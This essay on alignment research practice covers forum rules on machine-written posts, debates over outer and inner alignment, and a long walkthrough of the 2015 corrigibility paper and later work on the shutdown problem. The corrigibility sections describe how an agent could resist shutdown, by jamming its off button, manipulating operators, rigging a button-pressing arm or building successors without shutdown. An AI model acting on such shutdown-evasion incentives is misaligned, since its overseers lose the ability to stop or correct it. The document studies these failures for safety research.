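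The Alignment Forum is the most selective venue. According to its *Welcome and FAQ*, it keeps karma scores separate from LessWrong's. Posts from LessWrong are promoted only if somebody is looking for them. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator admitted that for a while nobody had been paying active attention to promoting posts or adding members. He planned to start again by reading people's comments on Forum posts and asking whether he would reliably promote them. He found it hard to say what made a comment good enough, and one user who had just been approved asked him why they had been.

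A theorist who writes careful posts but rarely comments could easily be overlooked under this method. Restricted membership can also prevent authors from correcting misunderstandings of their own work. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* was written by a doctoral student who had co-written a long post that appeared on the Forum under both authors' names, but who couldn't reply to comments on it there because he wasn't a member. The moderators replied that they find many new members through LessWrong, and that people could send them links to technical work published anywhere. Another user, whose LessWrong posts sometimes reached the Forum, thought the selection was haphazard and worried that their Forum profile would give visitors a misleading picture of their work.

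### When writing became cheaper than reading

All these filters date from a time when a long post took much longer to write than to read. Length showed that the author had cared enough to spend an evening on an idea, though not that the idea was good. Language models have changed this. If an author produces a post in five minutes with a chatbot and a reader needs ten to discover that it contains nothing, that one reader has lost more time than the author spent.

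Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, reported in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive" process they believed they had discovered while talking to a language model. The posts generally looked machine-written, and the evidence was usually a chat in which the model played a conscious AI. He suspected that the models were recommending LessWrong as a place to post. He asked for a standard article that moderators could show these authors, and another user wrote *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* in response.

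A daily reader of the EA Forum described a similar problem in *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*. The reader wanted to give newcomers a chance, but the full list of posts had become an "onslaught" of long pieces from new accounts, most with a single vote. Reading 15 to 20 vague titles was so tiring that the reader wanted to leave.

One commenter replied that karma already solves this, since a post that is hard to assess will get few votes and few people will see it. That protects people who only look at popular posts. But karma depends on somebody reading the unpopular ones, and the person complaining was one of the few who did. If these volunteers give up, a good first post from an unknown author will stay at one vote along with everything else.

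### LessWrong's rules on machine-written text

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) banned first-time writers from including any AI-generated text in their submissions. (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots.) Established users could use AI to help them write if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. They also had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post, which would restore some of the effort the software had saved them.

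The moderators replaced most of these rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026). They admitted that the rule about style had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently against new users and "very inconsistently" against existing ones. Authors must now use blocks that name the model for any text it wrote, even if a person edited it afterwards, and for any human text it substantially revised. Light editing by a model needs no label, and neither do facts or arguments that an author found with a model's help and then wrote up in their own words. Software now rejects posts that score too high for unlabelled AI text, whoever wrote them, and the moderators said they would lower the threshold.

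They were concerned about wasted time, but they also argued that a post is a kind of testimony. A reader who asks why the author is so confident about a claim learns little from hearing that a model added the sentence and the author doesn't really believe it. This seems especially important for conceptual work, where there is often no data to check a claim against. A theorist's report that an approach "feels stuck at the second lemma" is only worth reading if somebody did get stuck there.

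Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the rules treated very different kinds of help as the same. He often dictates a full draft, has a model turn it into prose using samples of his own writing as a guide, and edits the result. He thought the rules would have required him to label several of his most popular posts as machine-written. Moderators told him that those posts were fine and that the detector gave them a score of zero. He replied that he hadn't understood this from the policy and suggested rewording it.

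Nanda proposed letting authors declare that they stood by a text as if they had written every word. A moderator replied that people, including many users with high karma, are surprisingly bad at judging this about their own posts. To avoid the labels, anyone could message the moderators before publication and ask them to check a heavily edited draft. New users are less likely to know about this option, and the moderators told them that a first post made up mostly of labelled AI text would probably be rejected.

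The number of machine-written posts submitted to LessWrong is hard to estimate. The site displays rejected posts individually, and one user who searched the list in early 2026 found that moderators had manually cited AI writing as a reason for rejection about 12 times in six months. The same user counted 507 accepted posts in February alone and concluded that these manual rejections came to less than 1% of posts. That figure leaves out automatic rejections, which were the vast majority, so it is a poor measure of how much machine-written text was submitted. Raemon estimated that the site received 10 to 20 posts a day about awakened chatbots. At that rate, February would have brought 280 to 560 of them, roughly as many as the site accepted on all subjects. But his estimate comes from a different date and may not have held that month.

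The EA Forum labels posts that appear to be AI-written rather than rejecting them. It first asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but careful people disclosed more than they needed to, and some low-effort authors claimed to have edited their posts substantially. Since July 2026, a detection program called Pangram has sorted posts into four bands, from no label to almost entirely AI-written. Authors can see which label a draft will get within seconds of saving it, and they can ask moderators to change a label they think is wrong. Readers still have to decide whether a labelled post is worth their time.

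### What this means for unknown authors

Strict rules could both help and hurt independent researchers with no reputation. The EA Forum reader who asked for a ban did so because AI posts were burying newcomers' work. In the same discussion, someone who worked more than 60 hours a week said the choice was often between developing an idea with a chatbot and not posting it at all. The popularity of the proposed ban had already discouraged this person from sharing ideas. A rule that saves readers time will also prevent some posts that would have been worth reading.

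People who find it hard to write clear English have the most to lose. One LessWrong user said others found their thinking hard to follow, so they relied on Claude to translate it. They pointed out that in the same discussion, their comment written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes and their comment written without it had 1. Two comments prove very little, but it's easy to see why this person would want to keep using Claude.

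A rejected newcomer also loses the feedback they came for. In *Issue with AI alignment*, a newcomer whom LessWrong had turned away said a personal blog would have been no use, because the whole point of posting was to hear what others thought. This person was willing to be told that the ideas were bad, but wanted an explanation they could follow, and wondered how many others had experienced the same thing. In *A letter to the Editor*, another new member, who had read the rejected posts to learn what to avoid, supported the rule against machine-written posts but immediately worried about edge cases.

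Preprint servers, which host papers before peer review, face the same conflict. Cohen (2026), in *SocArXiv releases AI policy*, explains that the social science server SocArXiv wanted to keep out machine-written papers without spending too long on each submission. Its staff also had to consider the many independent researchers who want to meet scholarly standards but need guidance. Guidance takes time, and on a server or forum it usually has to come from the same few people who screen submissions. Paying peer reviewers could provide more guidance, though most academic journals rely on volunteers.

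LessWrong's moderators advise new authors to start with something short that leads with their strongest argument, and to ask in an open thread if they're unsure an idea will be welcome. A theorist with a 40-page framework could post one definition from it, in their own words, with an example that an existing definition gets wrong. A moderator can judge that in a few minutes, and if the example fails, the author learns something about the rest of the framework.

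## Can publishing early fix the wrong framing?

A misleading term can waste much more of readers' time than the ten minutes they lose to a confusing post, because people may build on the term for years without ever opening the post it came from.

Suppose the researcher publishes her definition of a world model as any internal state that varies with the surroundings, and a reader objects that this gives thermostats a world model. If the definition were only in a private notebook, she would probably cross it out. Having argued for it in public, she may decide instead that thermostats have "minimal" world models, and spend six months working out what makes one model more minimal than another. Meanwhile, two readers who missed the exchange start looking inside neural networks for states that vary with the input, without thinking to ask what the network can predict.

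The author became committed to a frame by defending it, while readers adopted its vocabulary. Either can happen without the other. An author can become committed to a frame by defending it in a post that nobody reads, and an author who changes her mind after a week can't make people stop using a term they have already adopted.

### What "outer" and "inner" alignment mean

Evan Hubinger and his co-authors introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019). Developers train a neural network by adjusting it to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. (In reinforcement learning, they adjust it to increase a reward instead.) Hubinger and his co-authors worried that the trained network might itself be an optimiser, searching for actions that serve an objective of its own. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective.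 Outer alignment means matching the loss function to what the designers want, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the loss function.

Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot and rewards it whenever a camera sees a tidy floor. If the robot learns to cover the camera, the company chose the wrong reward, and outer alignment has failed. Now suppose the reward is right, but every training room had its bin beside the door. The robot may learn to carry rubbish to doors, even in a building where the bins are elsewhere. If its objective has become putting rubbish by the door, inner alignment has failed.

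The second case probably explains much of the terms' appeal, since it shows why choosing the right reward might not be enough.

Richard Ngo, an agent-foundations researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, reviews this period in *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026). He thinks the idea that trained systems could have goals separate from their training objectives is so important that people now struggle to see how new it was. Another researcher doubted that the 2019 paper told specialists much they hadn't understood by 2015, but thought it helped many people who had missed the central problem understand it.

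### Turner's objection

Alex Turner had worked within this frame and proved a theorem about reward functions that he later thought did little for alignment. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he objected to a strategy in which designers capture what they want almost perfectly in a loss function, train the system on it, and get the system to care about nothing else.

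Turner thought the first step set the agent against its evaluator. An agent that wants high *evaluations* of its plans for making diamonds doesn't want diamonds, so it has a reason to find any worthless plan that would fool the evaluator. The designers would then need an evaluator that even a superintelligent agent couldn't fool. Turner was 95% confident that any such evaluator would give high scores to some plans for irrelevant reasons.

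He also said that a loss function doesn't have to describe the finished system, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. For example, a trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal.

His third argument was based on humans. Human brains contain reward circuitry, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his friends isn't trying to activate it. Turner inferred that human values arose through what counts as a failure of inner alignment under the frame. Researchers who try to prevent every such failure would therefore rule out the only process known to have produced human values.

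Turner guessed that this last piece of evidence was worth about one bit, meaning that it is twice as likely under his view as under the rival view. Someone who was 90% confident in the rival view should drop to about 82%. So even by his own estimate, the human case alone shouldn't convert a confident opponent.

The most important part for publishing is how people interpret failure. Researchers had failed to write a safe objective for making diamonds, or even for putting a strawberry on a plate. Within the outer/inner frame, those failures suggest that alignment is extremely hard. Turner thought they might only show that writing such objectives is the wrong approach. If he was right, researchers could collect accurate negative results for years and draw the wrong lesson from them.

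Quintin Pope, whose ideas contributed to the essay, compared this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no aliens in such a large universe. In Pope's view, the mistake was in how people had calculated the expected number of civilisations, and no amount of work on the many explanations they proposed for the aliens' absence would have exposed it. He concluded that the effort people have already put into a problem is a poor guide to how hard it will be once they drop a bad assumption.

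### Replies to Turner

Some readers wondered who held the view Turner was attacking. One had always treated outer and inner alignment as a checklist for finding flaws in a proposal and was surprised that anyone tried to solve them as separate problems. Turner had quoted an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that one generally can't point to parts of a system and call one "outer" and another "inner". Christiano used the terms mostly for a two-step plan, and Turner criticized that plan but exempted some other uses of the terms.

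That limit was easy to leave out. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley summarised the essay in two sentences in *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), describing the three-step plan as "prevalent" and omitting the exemption.

Others accepted much of the criticism but kept the split. One researcher agreed that inner alignment, as Hubinger later defined it, was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good system, and proposed revising the split into specifying the reward and then learning an adequate policy. Another thought the distinction was an excellent place to start but didn't expect each half to have its own solution, since tools for inspecting a network's internals would help with both.

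A more worrying reply was that Turner could be right about loss functions and wrong to find this encouraging. If a loss function only nudges a network in directions that nobody can predict, designers have less control than the old frame implied. Turner conceded that the old frame works in some settings. In chess, a program can check exactly who won, so it's fine to reward winning and not worry about what else the reward teaches.

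Using the frame as a checklist seems fairly harmless, but using it as a two-step plan could hide alternatives. Turner's account of nodding along for years is decent evidence that readers inherit vocabulary. But it is one person's recollection, and nobody knows what he would have believed without the paper. He might have lacked the idea of a trained system with its own goals, and so had less to criticise.

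"Risks from Learned Optimization" was also a long paper with careful definitions, which probably helped its terms spread. An author who spends another year polishing a mistaken framing may make it easier to adopt without correcting it.

### Names that make a claim

Turner returned to the subject in 2024 with an essay on the danger of suggestive names, which can lead readers to accept claims that nobody has argued for. "Reward", for example, sounds like something the system wants, but in training it is a number that determines how the system's parameters change. Whether a trained system wants that number is a separate question, and the word tends to make people assume that it does.

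His 2022 essay had already separated four things people mean by "loss function": the physical computation, the mathematical formula, a formula that supposedly represents a goal, and something an agent cares about. He wanted to keep the first two uses and replace the third with direct statements about what the system should value and how training would produce those values. He asked people to be more specific about the fourth, since an agent that cares about loss might want a low number in a particular register or might want to make perfect predictions.

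The term "goal misgeneralization" drew a similar complaint. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used it for cases in which a system pursues an undesired goal even though its designers specified the right one. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, 2026) objects that the name implies there is a correct way to generalise and that the system missed it. In the cleaning robot's training rooms, "take rubbish to the bin" and "take rubbish to the door" predicted the same rewards, so only the designers' intentions make the first correct. Still, a reader who remembers that the standard is the designers' can use the term without much confusion.

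The terms coined by the critics have had the same problem. Turner developed "shard theory", which describes values as many separate influences on decisions, each active in certain contexts. Ngo complained in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that it isn't a theory or even a hypothesis, and that it mostly restates the view that neural networks are collections of heuristics. The label also let people dismiss claims that didn't depend on shard theory. When Turner explained that a loss function works by supplying a series of updates, which is how training works, researchers tended to treat this as an interesting "shard theory perspective".

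Publishing did improve one of his terms. He had written that training carves "cognitive grooves" into a network, and he changed most uses of the phrase to "circuits" after readers found it vague.

### Ngo's case for protecting young ideas

Ngo blames a different kind of premature framing. He believes science advances when new concepts link together and replace an old ontology, meaning the basic categories people use to describe a subject. He writes in his retrospective that the early community around LessWrong had such concepts for thinking about advanced AI, but then gave up some of its clarity to win prestige and fit in with mainstream machine learning.

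He thinks academic publishing encourages this by expecting researchers to defend ideas one paper at a time. For years, most reinforcement learning theory covered only problems small enough to list every situation in a table, because it was easier to prove things about them. He points out that Newton and Darwin developed their ideas in books and letters.

In the ontology post, he argues that researchers should have treated alignment concepts as "butterfly ideas", too delicate to expose early to machine-learning audiences. Translating the concepts for those audiences took time and sometimes left the translators more confused. He now values such efforts much less, including his own paper on alignment and deep learning. But he concedes that mainstream researchers are good at pushing people to be precise and to read the existing literature, and that putting "out-of-context reasoning" in their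 terms may have helped Owain Evans and others do interesting experiments.

Ngo lists inner and outer alignment among the concepts that the mainstream failed to understand, while Turner wanted researchers to stop using them. One careful critic may want to protect an idea that another sees as the main obstacle, so advice to shelter good frames and discard bad ones is hard to follow at the time.

Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, also challenged Ngo's history in a published response. He replied that the supposedly clear-headed early period included MIRI's plan for a small team, perhaps with a single philosopher, to build a safe self-improving AI. Ngo questioned whether MIRI still held that plan in 2016 and argued that it would have failed gracefully, since its first step was theory. Dai's example still suggests that a group with its own concepts and few outsiders can hold a doubtful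 plan for years.

A longer response argued that a new ontology rarely displaces an old one until experiments can tell them apart, as the Michelson–Morley experiment helped to do for relativity. On this account, alignment ideas struggled in the 2010s mainly because the systems that could have provided evidence for them didn't exist yet. Ngo himself says that several of these concepts later won out because they described language models better, so publishing them early evidently didn't prevent their acceptance.

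He now applies the same criticism to newer terms such as "scheming", which he finds too vague for clear thought. One reply to the ontology post said that researchers already discuss scheming in more detail than he suggests, and that they can't put off experiments until they have a complete account of honesty. That seems right for experiments, because a rough term can still identify something to measure. But a theorist who proves a result about "scheming" has more to lose if the definition is wrong.

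### What experiments on fixation can show

Psychologists have produced a small version of the readers' problem in the laboratory. In studies published in 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith asked engineering designers to design things such as a car-mounted bicycle rack and a spill-proof coffee cup. One group received only the problem, while the other also saw an example solution. The second group's designs reproduced more of the example's features, including its flaws.

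Abraham Luchins's water-jar experiments from 1942 are closer to theoretical work, because the participants solved puzzles with exact answers. With jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units, they could measure 100 units by filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several puzzles of this kind, Luchins asked for 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3. The old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised the long method kept using it, while people who hadn't usually saw the short one.

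These results make it plausible that one worked-out frame can narrow what a theorist considers, but they are much weaker evidence about how long the effect lasts. Participants had minutes or hours to work on problems that the experimenters knew had better answers, while a theorist has years to notice a problem and can argue with people who never saw the example. Neither study tested whether publishing an idea commits its author to it, and in Luchins's experiment people became fixed on a method without defending it to anyone.

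### Would keeping the frame private help?

Ngo's retrospective contains an example of a framing that became fixed among colleagues. Rif Saurous, a graduate student in Tomaso Poggio's lab at MIT from 1997 to 2002, recalled in a comment on Ngo's draft that the group had decided that neural networks were not the way forward. They preferred methods with better theory that were easier to train, and let each reason reinforce the other. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, visited and showed them impressive results, but they couldn't get his methods to work themselves. By Saurous's account, it took about another decade and much faster hardware to show them they were wrong.

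The lab's experience fits neither side's view well. Its members kept their framing even though they had plenty of colleagues and a friendly outsider with evidence against it. Exposure seems to help only when the outsider can show people something they can check. Theorists are in a better position than Poggio's students were, because checking a counterexample to a definition takes no special equipment or training.

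Someone working alone has fewer chances to hear that counterexample before publication. MIRI has argued for doing some thinking in private, but its researchers could criticize each other's ideas. An independent author who doesn't share a framing may spend a year defending it against objections they came up with themselves and so could already answer.

Who reads a draft first probably matters more than whether it is shared publicly or privately. Before publishing his essay, Turner got feedback from Hubinger, Christiano and Rohin Shah, who had used or helped to create the ideas he was criticising. Saurous's comment led Ngo to change a claim about the history of learning theory. Turner and Ngo both showed drafts to people who knew the subject from a different perspective and were willing to engage with it.

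Those readers can be hard to find. One person replying to Ngo wanted to apply to alignment a school of cognitive science that stresses the body and environment. They said that technical readers found its assumptions foreign, while people who knew the school lacked the technical training. Their projects stopped because they had no realistic audience. This person seems less at risk of entrenching a bad frame than of never finding out whether the frame is good.

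Publishing an idea may also commit researchers to it less than it seems to. Turner and Ngo both publicly abandoned ideas they had built earlier work on. They aren't a representative sample, since people who stay attached to a bad framing don't write about abandoning it, but they show that researchers can give up a position after publishing it.

### Making a frame easier to drop

An author can offer two rival framings and a case where they give different results. For example, one definition of a world model might require that an observer can work out the effects of an agent's actions from its behaviour, while another might require that the agent's internals contain this information. An agent that always presses the left button could fail the first test but pass the second if it has a good internal model of what the right button does. A reader who sees both definitions is less likely to mistake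 either one for the problem itself.

Names need similar care. The author could call the behavioural definition "recoverability", which describes what the observer can do without implying that the agent understands anything, and save "world model" for the paragraph arguing that recoverability captures the ordinary idea. Dull names are harder to remember and search for, so the title can still use the familiar term. Writing the main claim once without the new term also helps. If the claim then sounds obvious or stops making sense, it relied too much on the term.

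An author needs only a sentence or two to say what the frame leaves out. For outer and inner alignment, the author might write, "This split assumes that the trained system has an objective, and it doesn't say whose intentions the designers should serve." The first clause covers a cleaning robot that has picked up a habit without pursuing any goal. The second covers what commenters have raised as a third alignment problem, which is that the people who build an advanced AI may not share everyone else's goals.

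Authors can also say in advance what would make them abandon the frame. Turner wrote that he would become more pessimistic about his approach if, within about a year, it hadn't led to experimentally verified insights that people would otherwise have missed. More than a year later, a reader quoted this to him and asked what he thought now. An author who concludes that the frame failed can say so at the top of the original post, where people who follow old links will see it.

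## What should a report of a failed formal approach contain?

An author who admits that an approach failed still has to decide how much of the failure to explain. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), one of the best-known papers in conceptual alignment research, consists largely of such an explanation. It addresses how to design an AI agent that lets people switch it off. The paper presents a promising construction, proves several results in its favour, and then shows that the construction fails.

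### An agent with an off switch

Most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can achieve more while it is running. For example, a robot that scores a point for every crate it packs scores no more points after someone switches it off. A simple robot can't prevent that, but a more capable one might jam its off button, talk its operators out of pressing it, or build a second robot that has no button.

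In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) described a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong hoped to make the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

Soares and colleagues turned this hope into a model with three steps. The agent takes an action, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and takes a second action. It always chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. The programmers start with two utility functions, which the paper writes as U with a subscript and which can be called N and S here. N scores normal work and may contain mistakes, which is why the programmers want a button. S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five conditions:

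1. If someone presses the button, U favours shutting down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. U favours building other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises N.

The authors had already rejected the obvious fix, a penalty for interfering with the button, because an agent that still stands to gain from interfering has a reason to search for methods that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They wanted an agent with nothing to gain from interfering, and they compared adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

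### Paying the agent not to care

The simplest combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Suppose the robot will pack ten crates if it works normally, but there is a 40% chance that someone will press the button before it starts. Shutting down on request earns one point, and refusing earns nothing. The robot could also spend one crate's worth of time jamming the button, which lowers the chance of a press to 10%, or annoying its operators, which raises the chance to 90%.

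| First action | Crates if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility, uncorrected | Correction | Expected utility, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 40% | 6.4 | +9 | 10 |
| Jam the button | 9 | 10% | 8.2 | +8 | 9 |
| Annoy the operators | 9 | 90% | 1.8 | +8 | 9 |

Without a correction, the robot jams the button. If shutting down earned 20 points, the robot would instead annoy its operators into pressing it, because that would be worth 18.9 points and working would be worth 14. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that an agent will give up some reward to prevent a press if the shutdown reward is too low, and to cause one if it is too high.

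A fixed reward of ten points solves the problem for this robot, but only until its circumstances change. If a new conveyor belt raises normal output to 20 crates and jamming still costs one, working is worth 16 points and jamming 18.1. The reward therefore has to change with the robot's expectations. Soares and colleagues adapted a technique of Armstrong's to do this:

- U = N, if nobody presses the button
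- U = S + f(a), if somebody does

where a is the agent's first action and

f(a) = E[N | no press; a] − E[S | press; a].

E[N | no press; a] is the value of N that the agent expects if it takes action a and nobody presses the button. Adding this amount compensates the agent for the work it will miss. Subtracting the other term cancels whatever it expects to gain from shutting down.

For normal work, f is 10 − 1 = 9, so a press is worth 1 + 9 = 10 points, the same as no press. Jamming is worth 9 points with or without a press. The robot therefore works normally, and it would still do so if shutting down earned 20 points, because f would fall to −10. It also shuts down when someone presses the button, because its first action has already fixed f, and obeying is worth 1 + 9 = 10 points while refusing is worth 0 + 9 = 9.

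The authors proved that such an agent always obeys the button, and that it won't accept even a tiny loss merely to change the chance of a press. If they had stopped there, they could have presented the construction as a success.

### Two ways the construction breaks

The first failure concerns condition 4. The original example is an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. In the packing example, suppose the robot writes software for a fleet of forklifts. Software that stops the forklifts when someone presses the button takes slightly longer to write, so the robot packs only 9.9 crates. With ordinary software it packs ten, but the forklifts keep driving after a press, which S scores at −1,000.

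The correction for the ordinary software is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010. After a press, the robot gets −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 points. The safe software gives it only 9.9, so the robot writes the ordinary software. Because f fully compensates for any accident, however bad, the robot won't give up a tenth of a crate to prevent one.

Soares and colleagues traced this to a conflict between their conditions. They had read condition 5 as requiring the agent to behave exactly like an N-maximiser until someone presses the button, and an N-maximiser has no reason to devote any resources to shutdown.

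In the second failure, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected score is 5. But it can build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of N *given no press* is 10. After tails, the arm presses the button and the correction gives the agent 10 points as well, so the agent builds the arm.

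The coin is still fair, and the agent has only arranged for bad luck to coincide with a press. This violates condition 3. If someone has already built an arm that presses the button after heads, the agent has a reason to remove it, which violates condition 2. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people will press the button.

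This doesn't contradict the theorem about costly interference, because the theorem covers actions that lower the expected value of N given no press, and building the arm raises it. The paper warned when it defined manipulative actions that many wouldn't fit its formula.

One paper says that the arm presses the button in the unlucky case of heads, when it should say tails. A reader can correct this slip immediately because the paper gives the payoffs.

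### The parts of a useful report

The paper contains seven things another researcher could use: the hope behind the approach, the conditions for success, the construction, the point where it fails, a minimal counterexample, an account of how far the failure extends, and some ideas for fixing the approach. Authors are unlikely to forget the construction, but the other six are easier to leave out.

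A report can state the hope behind the approach in one sentence, such as "An agent that doesn't care about its off switch has no reason to interfere with it." Keeping this separate from the formula lets readers reject the formula and still look for another way to produce indifference. The two are easy to confuse when they share a name. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia-style article, uses the term for a line of research whose aims include an AI that wants to preserve its switch even if it can modify itself. The 2015 formula doesn't achieve that, so "utility indifference fails" could mean either that this formula fails or that the whole aim can't be achieved.

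Stating the conditions lets the author be exact about what failed. The 2015 construction meets condition 1, fails conditions 2, 3 and 4, and meets condition 5 only on an interpretation that causes problems elsewhere. A reader can then disagree with one condition without rejecting the whole analysis. The authors themselves had doubts about condition 4, because they didn't know how much time an agent should spend making sure that its successors shut down. An agent that did this "at all costs" might waste valuable resources checking the same thing again and again.

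The construction breaks at the step an author would have to change. In the coin example, this is the phrase "given no press" in the correction, because the agent can affect what the absence of a press reveals about the coin. Anyone with a repair can then quickly test it against the counterexample.

Soares and colleagues suggested that the agent might reason about what *would have happened* without the press, and left the details to future work. One version would give the agent its original expectation of 5 points after any press. The arm would then be worth 10 points after heads and 5 after tails, or 7.5 on average, still more than watching. Another version would give the agent what the same coin toss would have earned without the press, which is nothing after tails. The arm would then be worth 5 points on average, the same as watching, and the agent wouldn't give up any points to build it.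 Neither version helps with the forklifts, because S still has no effect on the robot's choice of software.

The paper proves that this formula fails, but says only that it "seems possible" that no simple combination of the same form would work. It also reports that Armstrong's version avoids the forklift problem but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so that it takes bad gambles. Other reports should likewise distinguish between a proof that one construction fails and a suspicion that similar ones do too.

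They also ranked the problems by how fixable they seemed. They thought the coin problem might be fixable but expected more difficulty with the heavy machinery, since compensating the agent is central to the technique. Even a complete fix would leave S undefined. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building when someone presses the button, stopping all the machinery at once might endanger people nearby.

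The paper isn't a perfect model. A later LessWrong post, *a pedagogical guide to corrigibility*, calls the paper's notation clunky and re-explains the results as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility. An author can make results like these easier to follow by putting a worked numerical example next to the general formula.

### Researchers who built on the failure

Ryan Carey was one of the first to test the idea elsewhere, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI learns what a person wants while trying to help them. Carey used a deliberately naive kind of indifference. The system's reward for shutting down was only what it expected once it had reached the button, so it could still have a reason to avoid the button earlier or to turn itself into an agent without one. This method therefore also failed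 to preserve shutdown in subagents, which suggests that the problem with condition 4 isn't specific to the three-step model, although the failure of a naive version is only weak evidence about better ones.

Holtman tried to repair the formula in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019). He tested correction functions in a simulator, where an agent could lobby people to change when they pressed the button. His final version compensates the agent for the work it loses and stops it from considering, at earlier steps, what it could gain from shutdown. An appendix compares this version with earlier corrections. Holtman also proved that his agent is corrigible in a large set of universes, not just the simulated one. He admitted that in some corner cases the agent's prediction of when someone will press the button still affects its actions.

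*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* later offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems, one of them based on the 2015 paper. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended $75,000 to support the contest. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed part of his entry into *The shutdown problem* (2024).

Thornley kept the requirements that an agent obey the button, leave it alone and otherwise be useful. He set aside the one about successors. The 2015 theorems covered agents that maximise expected utility and showed that they often have *incentives* to interfere. Thornley's three theorems cover a wider class and identify when an agent will act on those incentives:

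- Under six conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
- An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference.
- The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to prevent or cause a press later.

He illustrates the second theorem with an agent that discovers facts. The agent can have a short life or a long one and discover between zero and five facts in either. For a given length of life, it always prefers to discover more facts. That makes 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. If the agent's preferences are complete and consistent in the ways the theorem requires, it can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs. It prefers one life to the other in the remaining 30 or more, so it may care about the button.

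Researchers can use Thornley's theorems to decide where to look for a solution. An agent that is certain to leave the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so he went through them one by one. An agent with a correction term violates the condition that its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Thornley thought this approach showed some promise, but he cited the failures reported in 2015 and turned instead to agents that have no preference between some pairs of outcomes. Because Soares and colleagues had explained what went wrong, he needed only one sentence to deal with their construction.

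The paper probably drew some of this attention because it introduced the term "corrigible" to the field and posed a simple problem that nobody had solved, not only because it reported its failure well. Many later authors have used its list of conditions but not its correction term.

### Provable corrigibility in 2025 and 2026

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restated the five conditions almost unchanged. He thought indifference methods removed some incentives but didn't ensure honesty or pass obedience on to new agents. His agent has five separate utilities. In order of priority, they cover waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. He chose the weights so that a gain on the task can never outweigh a violation of any of the other four.

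This changes condition 5. Before anyone presses the button, the agent now pursues its task only as far as the higher-ranked utilities allow, instead of behaving exactly like an N-maximiser. Nayebi proved that in a one-round game his design meets the conditions except condition 4, which makes no sense in a single round. He then proved a weaker guarantee for agents that can create other agents. If the system learns the utilities with small errors, the chance that it violates a safety condition stays within a limit.

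Nayebi also proved that no single reward can meet all five conditions in a certain class of environments. This generalises the 2015 result, but it assumes that shutting down earns nothing, that some catastrophic states earn a positive reward, and that the agent can permanently replace its rewards with a very high one. His own one-round agent maximises a weighted sum, which is also a single number, so a reader who remembers only "a single reward can't work" would rule out more than he proved.

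*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) does use a single reward. The construction lets the agent refuse any shutdown or change to its goal without penalty. It rewards each action according to how well the action would turn out *if the agent refused*, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent has no reason to work to block a request it can refuse without penalty, and the bonus makes accepting better than refusing. Nayebi's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes an agent that gives some weight to future rewards. Hudson's agent considers only its immediate reward, which it receives before it carries out the action.

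The 2015 examples are also a useful test of this design. Under Hudson's reward, an agent that refused to shut down after tails would still get nothing for tails, so building the arm is worth 5 points, the same as watching. The forklifts remain a problem for the basic version. An agent that refused to shut down would pack ten crates with the ordinary software and 9.9 with the safe software, so it would still write the ordinary software. Hudson claims that her basic transformation meets conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5, and she adds an extension for condition 4. This fits the guess in the 2015 paper about which failure would be harder to fix.

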